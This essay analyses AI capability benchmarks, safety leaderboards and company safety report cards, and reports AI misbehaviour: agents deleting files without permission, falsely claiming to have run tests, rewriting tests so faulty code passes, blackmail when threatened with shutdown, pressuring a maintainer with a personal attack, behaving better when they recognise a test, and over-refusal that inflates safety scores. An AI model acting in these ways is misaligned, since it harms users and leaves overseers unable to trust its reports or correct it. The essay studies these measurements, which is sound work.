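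Raters that choose different tests get different winners. On the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. But Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 was ahead by 167 to 164 on software tests alone. On GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis launched in November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite weak software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they picked fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government and real estate. That choice is defensible for tracking the frontier, but a property company would want a different set of fields.

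### A tie on the index and 17 points apart at work

Epoch has tested its own index against models' performance on tasks closer to real work. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders marked the results against the standards Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

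*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the first round, in which Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. The two were also almost level on Epoch's index, so it predicted that comparison well. It did much worse the next month. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a score of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra and a score 17 points higher for Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on the index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

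Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work, despite the score of 65%. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about the models, which would have misled a manager who didn't check the setup. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, which is also the easiest kind to put in a benchmark.

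In the November round, models also preferred their own output to better human work. This bias need not change the ranking much in an index with AI judges if all the judges favour AI work equally, since the index compares models with each other. But it is a reason to doubt that a high grade means the work would satisfy a person.

The Epoch study is small and covers one employer's work. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average gap of 17 points across 11 tasks would only just stand out from chance. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing tasks that models can already do makes it easier to compare the best models, but it also makes "none met the standard" less surprising.

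### Small gaps in score, large gaps in finished work

The Remote Labor Index is a broader check that tests AI agents on paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

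When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Scale AI, which helped create the test, found that the quality of 45.6% of the failed submissions was too poor for a client to accept, and that 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with empty folders or videos cut short. Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, partly because of better software around the model. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

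Anthropic's figures for three models can be compared with those models' scores on the Intelligence Index. *Smartest isn't most used* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026) provides the scores for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.4 | about 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | about 21% |

The model with the highest index score also did best on the freelance projects, and the two models with similar scores did about equally well. But Fable 5.2's score is only 11% higher than Opus 5.5's, while its automation rate is about twice as high. Three models are far too few to establish a general relationship, and the settings may have differed between the tests. Still, a buyer who expected automation rates to be proportional to index scores would have badly underestimated the difference between these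 two models.

An index therefore seems to forecast well when the gap between two models is wide, or when the buyer's work resembles the tests. It is a poor guide to choosing between models a point or two apart, and it can't show how much of the models' work a client would accept.

These failures have a different cause from those of the star rating. Some of a fund's past return is luck, which fades after the fund earns its stars. A released model keeps its abilities unless its developer changes it, so the main danger is that the buyer's tasks differ from the tests. The tests can also be faulty. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch reviewed benchmarks in October, it graded one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge another four.

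### Making a model pay for bad guesses

Most of the index measures capability, but it also includes a hallucination rate, which matters for safety because a model that invents a drug dose can do more harm than one that declines to answer. The rate comes from AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions on subjects including health, law and software. When a model doesn't answer a question correctly, the hallucination rate measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%.

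Suppose a model knows the answers to 1,500 of the questions. The table shows how its treatment of the other 1,500 affects its score, ignoring partly correct answers.

| What it does with the other 1,500 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines them all | 50% | 0% | 10.0 |
| Guesses on 300 and gets 60% right | 56% | 9% | 10.1 |
| Guesses on 300 and gets 40% right | 54% | 13% | 9.7 |
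| Guesses on them all and gets 40% right | 70% | 100% | 7.0 |

Under these weights, the strategy in the last row is the worst, and this model should guess only when it is more likely than not to be right. The same strategy would be the best if accuracy were the only measure.

The penalty is too small to keep a model that often guesses out of first place. The Decoder noted that Opus 5 led the index in the summer of 2026 despite a hallucination rate of 50%, which was that high because the model tended to answer even when it was unsure. Leading models differ widely on this rate, which was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in Artificial Analysis' results from October and November. If GPT-6.2 Astra matched Argon's rate without giving fewer correct answers, it would gain 2.75 points on the index, as much as it would from an 18-point improvement on FrontierCode. That is enough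 to change the ranking when scores are close, so a developer that wants to rank higher has some reason to reduce hallucinations.

AutomationBench-AA applies a stricter rule to actions. Each task has goals the model must achieve and conditions, called guardrails, that it must not disturb. A model that achieves every goal but breaks one guardrail gets zero for the task. Both measures are narrow, and a buyer who looks only at the total won't notice either. But a commercial ranking can use such measures to penalize carelessness without a separate safety score.

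### Do buyers follow the ranking?

VentureBeat reports that developers and business buyers watch Artificial Analysis' rankings closely. It also says AI companies had long cited, in their marketing, three of the tests that were dropped in version 4.0 of the index. Fund companies advertise their star ratings in much the same way. Neither the attention from buyers nor the use in marketing shows that a higher score brings in customers.

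The Stochastic Parrot, a website that publishes automated statistical analyses, looked for a connection in November. It used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models and displays the Intelligence Index on its rankings page. The sample was the 26 models that had an index score and made OpenRouter's daily top 50 by tokens at least once between 3 October and 1 November.

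It found no relationship between score and use. Opus 5.5 had the highest score in the sample but ranked fifth in use, with 26.9 trillion tokens. The most used model, GLM-5.3-Flash, handled 55.1 trillion tokens and had a below-median score of 27.8.

This is only weak evidence that rankings don't matter. In the main estimate, a model that scored ten points higher handled about 14% fewer tokens, but the margin of error runs from half as many to about 49% more. Adjusting for price changes the estimate to 25% more and raises the upper limit to more than three times as many. A sample this small could easily fail to show an effect far bigger than the 6% of assets that a fifth star brings a fund.

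The sample selection may also hide an effect. A weak model reaches the top 50 only if something else, such as a low price, attracts users, so the data exclude weak models that few people use. Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. GLM-5.3-Flash handled about twice as many tokens as Opus 5.5, so if Opus 5.5 cost more than twice as much per token, customers spent more on it. OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that buy directly from a developer.

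Even a precise result of zero would be hard to interpret, because a sensible buyer may study the ranking and still choose a model well down the list. A model at the top of the index can cost many times as much to run as one that is good enough for sorting emails. Fund investors rarely face such a large difference in price.

There is much less evidence that AI rankings affect where money goes than that fund ratings do. Economists studying funds had thousands of funds, decades of records and the 2002 change to the rating formula. The Stochastic Parrot compared 26 models over a single month, and it can't separate the effect of a model's score from that of its quality. Share prices are not an easy substitute because, for example, investors in Google's parent company also own a huge advertising business.

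Revisions to the index could provide a better test. A researcher could take models that moved up or down only because Artificial Analysis changed its tests or weights, and check whether their traffic changed relative to models that kept their places. Models that had been on sale for several months would make better subjects than Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The September revision erased Fable 5.1's five-point lead, but both models had come out in the first three days of that month, so their traffic was probably changing fast anyway.

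## Safety leaderboards for models and the ways a safety score can mislead

Most of the Intelligence Index measures ability, so a model that often guesses can still come first. Late in 2026, the companies behind the two best-known AI rankings began ranking safety separately. Arena released its Alignment Index on 8 October, and Artificial Analysis released a Safety Index on 1 December. Two days later, Arena added a ranking of how agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) handle dangerous requests.

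### What Arena counts as misaligned

An aligned model does what its users want, including things they would not think to mention. Arena uses its Alignment Index to look for failures in the tasks that visitors give to models on its site, such as fixing software or researching a topic. Arena (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 of these sessions. The index covers three kinds of failure, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, from the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026).

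| Failure | Example | What a judge has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | Deleting files while fixing a bug | What the user allowed |
| False attribution | Crediting a quotation to a report that doesn't contain it | The report |
| "Deceptive completion" | Saying that the software passed its tests without running them | The log of what the model did |

Deceptive completion is often the easiest to judge, because the log shows whether the model ran the tests. Unauthorised action is harder to judge. A user who asks a model to tidy up a project has presumably allowed it to delete something, and two careful readers could disagree about how much.

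A log also isn't enough to establish that a model was "deceptive." CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, separates ordinary errors, which are failures of reliability, from cases where a model conceals something because that serves its objective. A false report of finished work could be either, and it misleads the user in both cases. But as models become more capable, they may make fewer errors and may also get better at concealment.

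Nobody can read 90,000 long sessions, so a count on this scale needs an AI judge that works from a rubric, a written set of scoring rules. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes how researchers built one. They read sessions themselves and chose two bad habits to count: overselling, when an agent suggests that its work is more complete or better checked than it is, and weakening human oversight or review. For each habit, the judge followed a fixed procedure through the transcript and gave a yes-or-no answer. The researchers validated the judge before relying on its counts.

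Human review matters because serious failures are rare. Suppose a model fails in 2% of its 3,333 sessions (the average per model for Arena's 27 models), and the judge catches 90% of those failures but wrongly flags 2% of the clean sessions. It will flag about 125 sessions, and only 60 will contain a failure. A person can read 125 sessions and discard the false alarms. Finding the seven missed failures would mean reading the other 3,200 sessions.

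AI judges can also be biased towards their own answers. Arena found in September 2026 that they choose their own answers 70% more often than people do, so if people chose a model's answer in 40% of comparisons, the model itself would choose it in 68%. A rubric leaves less room for taste than a free choice between two answers, but readers of any safety ranking still have reason to check whose model did the judging.

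### The first results and what they leave out

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. IT之家 reported that several OpenAI models were near the top, with Opus 5.5 in sixth place and Claude Fable in ninth. But Arena found that leading models still deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

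A high rank means only that other models did worse. Three weeks before the index appeared, OpenAI disclosed cases of its models fabricating information and hiding from testers, according to *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI added that it didn't think the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

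The index also covers a particular mix of work. In one week of Arena's agent traffic, 75.6% of 128,244 sessions used at least one tool, and 41.1% ran typed commands on a computer. A model that only writes text can't delete a file. If 1% of the sessions with typed commands involved a destructive action, and no others did, the rate across all sessions would be 0.4%. A software company that runs commands in every session would then face more than twice the average risk.

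Very rare failures may not appear in the count. If a failure never occurred in 3,333 sessions, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,100, by the usual rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. At that rate, a week with as much traffic as Arena's would produce about 115 cases.

AI agents can also harm people who aren't using them. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that submitted a code change to matplotlib, a software project. After a human maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting the change. A ranking based on what users want could miss such behaviour if the agent's own user didn't mind it.

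### Dangerous questions and tempting targets

The older way to score safety is to ask a model for something harmful and see what it answers. AILuminate, which MLCommons released in December 2024, does this for 12 kinds of hazard and gives each model one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Most of the grades compare the model with a set of reference models. A model rated Good gives roughly as many hazardous answers as the reference models, and one rated Very Good gives less than half as many as they do. To be rated Excellent, a model must give hazardous answers less than 0.1% of the time, so a model that refused every question would get the top grade.

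The Safety Index is meant to close that loophole. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index tests each model on harmful requests and on harmless ones about the same kind of harm. The score combines the share of harmful requests the model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the first. One of the index's five tests also checks whether refusals hold up when the user tries common tricks to get around them.

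How well this works depends on the kind of average. If an ordinary weighted mean counts refusals of harmful requests twice as much as answers to harmless ones, a model that refuses everything would score 67. A model that refuses 60% of the harmful requests and answers 75% of the harmless ones would score only 65. A harmonic mean, which drops to zero when either part does, would put the second model far ahead. Even then, a developer could gain points by making its model a little too cautious, as long as refusals carried the greater weight. That would hurt people with good reasons to ask, such as a nurse checking which dose of a drug is dangerous.

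Artificial Analysis chose to start with harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends on judgement or context. It drew up its wider list of risks in partnership with Nvidia and Microsoft, with support from more than 20 other organisations. Several of these partners make models, so some rated companies helped decide what counts as a risk. The list leaves deception and malicious use of tools to a future version, so the index currently has little in common with Arena's Alignment Index.

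The index tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but it tests open-weight models without any separate safety filter. These conditions realistically reflect what a determined attacker would face. However, the developer of a proprietary model can raise its score by improving the filter without changing the model, and a business that adds its own filter to an open-weight model may be safer than the score implies.

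Arena's December ranking tests models' actions rather than their answers. The Chinese site 凤凰网科技 reports in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) that Arena picked 735 requests involving cyberattacks, fraud or invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. Fifteen open-weight models each tried every request five times inside a sealed-off computer, and other models judged whether they had helped. On average, the tested models complied in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, 8.4% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

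The average model complied at least once in five attempts with 28.8% of the requests. That is higher than the 15% rate for single attempts, but well below the 56% expected if every attempt had an independent 15% chance of going wrong. The failures must therefore cluster on certain requests. The average model refused about 71% of the requests all five times and complied with the other 29% in roughly half of its attempts. A developer can look for what that 29% have in common. Models complied more often with requests involving fraud (18.9%) than cyberattacks (11.6%), perhaps because a fraudulent email looks so much like an ordinary one.

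A judge who reads only the final message could badly misjudge these results, because 凤凰网科技 says that in 29.5% of cases the model had already taken some action before it refused. Models that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, against 2.1% for those that began by writing a reply. Requiring every agent to write something first might not make it safer, since models may start with a tool because they haven't noticed that the request is dangerous.

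*ODCV-Bench* gives agents 40 staged jobs, none with a malicious user, in which breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule would help to meet a performance target. One version of each job explicitly instructs the agent to hit the target, and the other only puts it under pressure to do so. Each run gets a severity score from 0 to 5, and the misalignment rate is the share of scenarios that score 3 or more.

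Because of that cutoff, the misalignment rate leaves out less severe violations. An agent that commits a violation of severity 2 in all 40 scenarios has a misalignment rate of zero and an average severity of 2. An agent that scores 5 in ten scenarios and 0 in the rest has a rate of 25% but an average severity of 1.25. *ODCV-Bench* publishes both numbers, so readers can see the difference. Feedbagel's *New Benchmark Reveals High Rates of Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations* reports misalignment rates between 1.3% and 71.4% for the first 12 models.

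| Test | What the model faces | How it could score well without being safe |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Index | Ordinary jobs from real users | Ask permission for every small step |
| AILuminate | Hazardous questions | Refuse everything |
| Safety Index | Harmful and harmless requests | Rely on a filter that covers only these harms |
| Arena's December ranking | Dangerous jobs in a sealed-off computer | Refuse anything that looks like fraud or hacking |
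| ODCV-Bench | A target that is easier to hit by breaking rules | Recognise the staging and behave |

The published results don't allow a fair comparison of how these tests rank the same models. AILuminate's first grades covered models from 2024, and ODCV-Bench's first results covered models from 2025, long before GPT-6.1 Sol existed. Arena plans to run its December test on proprietary models but has not yet done so. A model can refuse every request for help with fraud and still lie about whether it ran the tests, so disagreement between two safety rankings of the same models won't prove that either is wrong.

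### Scores that rise with ability

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren, Basart and colleagues, tested whether safety benchmarks measured anything separate from ability. They reduced each model's results on standard capability tests to one number and found that many safety scores followed it closely. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, get higher safety scores and announce progress on safety without having done any safety work, which the paper called safetywashing.

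Later results for agents show that the problem depends on the test. *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, part of Princeton's HAL leaderboard, lists accuracy and safety scores for 11 agents handling airline customer service, and the two scores have a correlation of about 0.90. Some of that correlation is built into the test, because an agent has to follow the airline's policies to do the job properly, so one mistake can lower both scores.

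A rater can partly correct for this by comparing each model's safety score with the score expected for its ability. A straight line fitted to the 11 agents predicts a safety score of 0.91 for the agent with 59.2% accuracy, which scored 0.95, and 0.95 for the agent with 72.3% accuracy, which scored 0.93. The weaker agent leads by 0.02 on the plain safety ranking and by 0.06 after allowing for ability. The line is rough because it is based on only 11 agents. But a developer that wanted credit for safety work would need a model that scored above the line, and making the model bigger wouldn't be enough on its own.

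On another test, safety scores don't track capability because nearly every agent scores close to the maximum. In Princeton HAL's *Safety on GAIA*, the top 11 agents on safety all score at least 0.99, though their accuracy runs from 20.0% to 74.7%. GAIA consists of research questions, which offer few chances to break a rule, so buyers can't learn much about an agent's safety from a high score.

ODCV-Bench gives a better reason to think that safety can be separate from capability. In its first results, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the worst rate of rule violations, though it was one of the most capable models tested. An agent under pressure to meet a target may need some ingenuity to break a rule effectively, so greater capability can lower a model's safety score as well as raise it.

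Arena's Alignment Index also seems to measure something other than coding ability. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the leaders on alignment in October, but at its highest setting it was only 13th on Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November. Opus 5.5 was second and Grok 4.7 was outside the top 15. The comparison is loose, since some of the models ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol in November were not yet out in October. Arena keeps the Alignment Index on a separate page. The signals it shows beside the Coding Index cover task completion, praise and complaints, steerability and reliability with typed commands, so a buyer who looks only there won't learn which models delete files.

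### Models that know they are being tested

Suppose an agent would break a rule in 10% of real jobs, but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. The rate that a rater measures is then:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose an agent acts unsafely 10% of the time, but never when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises half of the tests, its measured failure rate is 5%. If its successor recognises 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 2%, and a leaderboard records a 60% improvement in a model that is as dangerous as before. A fund that buys greener shares for its reporting date gets the same benefit, but somebody at the fund has to decide to do it, whereas a model can learn in training to behave better on tests without its developer intending it.

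More realistic tests help. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute describes a tool that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. The institute built it on Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing framework, and found that the added realism substantially reduced evaluation awareness. But the setting has to stay realistic to each new generation of models, and a model that has stopped mentioning the test may still have noticed it.

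Arena argues that this favours its own approach. In its October funding announcement, quoted by IT之家, it said that fixed benchmarks fail once a model detects that it is being tested. Arena's visitors bring real jobs, which give a model fewer clues that it is in a test. This is a good argument for the Alignment Index, but it applies less well to the December ranking. The requests there came from real people, but the models worked in a sealed-off computer with nobody to answer them.

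Models can also cheat by breaking the test itself. A coding agent that can't fix a fault might rewrite the test so that the faulty program passes. CSIS explains that models sometimes cheat because they put winning ahead of stated or implied constraints. Cheating inflates the score on a capability test but ought to count as a failure on a safety test, provided the rater checks how the model got its result. The same run can therefore raise a model's rank on one leaderboard and lower it on another.

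### When a stronger reward makes things worse

A developer that tries to improve its safety score without gaming the leaderboard can still end up with a less safe model if the work worsens something the leaderboard doesn't measure.

Suppose a developer has 100 safety engineers. It assigns m of them to problems that a leaderboard scores, such as refusing harmful requests, and u of them to problems that it doesn't, such as rare failures in long jobs. Each kind of work has diminishing returns, so four times as many engineers achieve only twice as much:

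total safety = √m + √u, where m + u = 100

The developer, however, cares about its own interests, which we can write as w × √m + √u, where w is how much it values measured safety relative to unmeasured safety. A more influential leaderboard raises w. The developer will move engineers between the two until one more would be worth as much to it on either side, which happens when m ÷ u = w². Suppose w was 0.5 before the leaderboard existed, so the developer had neglected the measured problems.

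| Value of measured safety (w) | Engineers on measured problems | Engineers on unmeasured problems | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no leaderboard) | 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |

A modest reward helps because it corrects the neglect. Raising w from 1 to 2 undoes the whole gain, and at 3 the model is less safe than it was before anyone ranked it. Measured safety on the leaderboard would still rise steadily, from 4.5 to 9.5.

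Two changes could make the strong reward work. One is for the developer to hire more engineers. With w at 3, it would need about 113 to get back to the original 13.4, and 125 to match the best row in the table. A leaderboard could plausibly lead to that hiring if it brought new money into safety, but not if it only moved existing staff around.

The other is that work on measured problems may help with the rest. Suppose each engineer on measured problems also contributes as much to the unmeasured ones as half an engineer would. With the same four divisions of staff, total safety becomes 14.0, 15.7, 16.7 and 16.9, so a stronger reward now helps at every step. Teaching a model to be honest about its work might carry over in this way, while teaching it to refuse a list of known requests probably carries over much less. A rater can't choose how a developer trains its models, but it can favour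 tests that are hard to pass unless the model has learned behaviour that carries over to unmeasured problems.

### Failure rates that came down

Developers have sometimes fixed a failure after its rate became public. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs of a staged scenario in which an executive planned to shut it down. It later reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, released that October, and the models that followed never did so in that test. Chance can't explain a fall from 96% to zero, and Anthropic had an obvious reason to improve on a result it had published.

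It is harder to say how much safer the models became, because Anthropic wrote the scenario itself and a famous test is easy to recognise. The fix worked for that one scenario but didn't remove the wider problem. Anthropic kept searching for agentic failures, and its account of its research in summer 2026 describes those it found under controlled conditions.

Cheating may be another example. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This improvement would matter more than a perfect score on a single scenario, since cheating spoils many kinds of work. But customers complain when a coding agent fakes its results, so developers had a commercial reason to fix the problem whether or not anyone published cheating rates.

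The Alignment Index can't have caused the improvement between generations that Arena found, because that improvement happened before the index existed. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also describes models as becoming more aligned on several measures as they grow more capable, but too slowly to match the higher stakes. If a model fails half as often per task but people give it five times as many tasks, the number of failures still rises by 150%.

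Arena's December ranking could provide a cleaner test, because it scored each model before the next versions came out. MiniMax now has a public failure rate of 44.2% to bring down. Arena could run the company's next model on the original 735 requests and on a fresh set from later conversations, after checking that the old model fails about equally often on both. If the new model complied with 10% of the old requests and 40% of the new ones, MiniMax would mostly have trained it to handle the original set. If both rates fell to 10%, the improvement would extend to requests MiniMax had never seen.

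## Report cards on AI companies' safety practices

Report cards try to judge the AI company itself. No test of a model, such as running Arena's 735 requests on MiniMax's next one, shows whether its developer would delay a profitable release or listen to an employee who reported a danger. Graders read policies, safety reports and news stories, and send out questionnaires. Much of their evidence therefore comes from the companies they grade, as Morningstar's did when it relied on surveys from fund companies.

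The best-known report card is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute has published four times since December 2024. Competition may reward profit over safety, and the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to counter this by making companies' practices easy to compare. A two-page summary from the institute describes the aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

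### How the panel reaches a grade

The July 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators, grouped into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Whether outsiders test models before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Whether a measured danger triggers a set response |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that surpasses people |
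| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Whether the company publishes its models' standing instructions |

The institute's staff gathered evidence until 3 June and sent each company 35 questions, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, each deciding how to weight the indicators. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains. It doesn't grade on a curve, so the companies could all pass or all fail.

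Current Harms is the only domain defined by demonstrated outcomes, and it makes up a sixth of the overall score. The other five cover what companies do, plan and disclose. This weighting is reasonable for a report card on management, but readers can infer little from a good grade about how often a company's model deletes someone's files.

### Four editions of grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* covered six companies, and later editions added three more. Z.ai appeared as Zhipu AI in the first two editions.

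| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) |
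| xAI | 0.75 (D−) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

The six companies in every edition averaged 1.25 at first, then 1.57, 1.74 and 1.63. So grades rose for a year and then slipped a little, but the panel and the indicators changed too, and small movements mean very little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03. If five experts graded each domain, OpenAI received 30 grades, and three of them coming in one step lower would account for the whole drop. Two experts had also left the panel since the previous edition and one had joined. (The July report itself gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text.)

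DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then more than halved. I doubt that its conduct changed that much in either direction.

The December 2025 edition was the first to give the experts a summary of Chinese regulation. This may explain part of the rise, since both Chinese companies from the previous edition gained at least half a point. But the experts still had the summary for the July 2026 edition, so it can't explain the fall.

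Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in July 2026, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta answered the institute's questionnaire, which it had failed to do in December, while xAI stopped answering it. Meta's grades improved in four domains, including Information Sharing, which raised its overall score. Its grade for Current Harms, the domain based on outcomes, fell from D+ to D−, although the institute had also added indicators on safety incidents and military use to that domain.

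### Stanford's transparency scores

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower, using 100 indicators to measure how much developers disclose about their models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) says the index is meant to encourage developers to share more.

At first that seemed to work. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. All eight developers in both editions improved, by 19 points on average, though AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI only one. Instead of searching for all the information themselves, the researchers asked developers to submit reports for the second edition. The average developer disclosed information on about 17 indicators that it had not previously made public. This is the clearest case of an AI report card changing companies' behavior, though the change was limited to filling in a report.

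After that gain, the average fell 18 points to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Part of the fall comes from the method, because the researchers added indicators and made several others harder to satisfy, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains. Four of the 13 companies were also new. If those four averaged 20, for example, the other nine averaged about 49, and the newcomers would account for half of the fall.

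The large American developers ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to be highly transparent. If so, a ranking can embarrass the most secretive companies into disclosing more, but it won't lead the rest to disclose much more.

The AI Agent Index, another academic project, describes individual agents without grading or ranking them, so developers have no rank to lose. Its researchers fill in a standard form for each agent, using public documents and correspondence with the developer, so readers can see which safety questions have no public answer. The first edition covered 67 agents and the second covered 30, so the two can't be compared directly.

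### What companies did with the advice

The Future of Life Institute's summer *AI Safety Index* (2025) listed changes that companies could make "with relatively modest effort". The July 2026 edition shows whether companies made them.

| Advice in July 2025 | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic should publish its whistleblowing policy | Published |
| Google DeepMind and Meta should do the same | Some details shared, but no full policy published |
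| xAI should do the same | Not published |
| xAI should strengthen its draft safety framework | Framework published, but the panel gave it a D |
| Zhipu AI and DeepSeek should publish safety frameworks | Not published |
| Everyone should publish a first plan for controlling the advanced AI they hope to build | The panel found no credible plan at any leading company |

Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is the best candidate for a case where the index influenced a company. The Future of Life Institute asked for the policy in July 2025. By that November, according to the institute's winter *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic had answered the questionnaire, shared more details of the policy and promised to publish it. The policy was public by the next edition. But the institute's progress notes record what changed and not why, and California had meanwhile passed SB 53, which protects whistleblowers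 at AI companies. The law doesn't require a company to publish its whole policy, so the index may have made some difference. OpenAI had published its own policy earlier, after journalists revealed that the company restricted what departing employees could say.

The law is a stronger rival explanation for the safety frameworks. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. The institute says companies updated their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Z.ai and DeepSeek, which are based in China and got the same advice, still had not published one.

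No law required companies to answer the institute's questionnaire. In *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, cited the responses as evidence that companies were taking the index more seriously. Four of the five American companies had answered by then, and Tegmark also pointed to Google's new openness about whistleblowing. This is fair evidence that companies care what the graders write about them. Answers describing practices that companies adopted because of an earlier grade would have been better evidence that the grades change what companies do.

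Some practices disappeared after the panel praised them. In July 2025, the panel credited Anthropic for running the only trials in which people attempted biological tasks with a model's help, and for not training on users' data. By December, Anthropic had left such a trial out of its latest round of testing and had begun training on users' conversations by default. In July 2026, the panel found that no company had run such a trial on the flagship model under review.

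Companies also retreated from more important promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B− in the same edition, apparently because its framework was the most detailed. A developer looking only at the grades could conclude that a detailed framework makes up for a weaker pledge.

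### Objections to the graders

The most serious problem with these report cards is that they can reward companies for paperwork. Meta scored reasonably well for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, but the panel marked it down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company.

The graders can catch such a gap when it reaches the news. Otherwise they have to trust the company, and the institute admits it can't independently verify what companies tell it. The institute also leaves out some important practices, such as spending on security against model theft, because companies rarely disclose them. Reviewers with confidential access can check some of this.

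Two of the indicators reward cooperation with the institute. One is whether a company answered the questionnaire, and the other is whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The second looks more like a test of opinion than of safety practice. If all ten indicators in that domain counted equally, the two together would make up about 3% of the overall score, so neither would change the result much.

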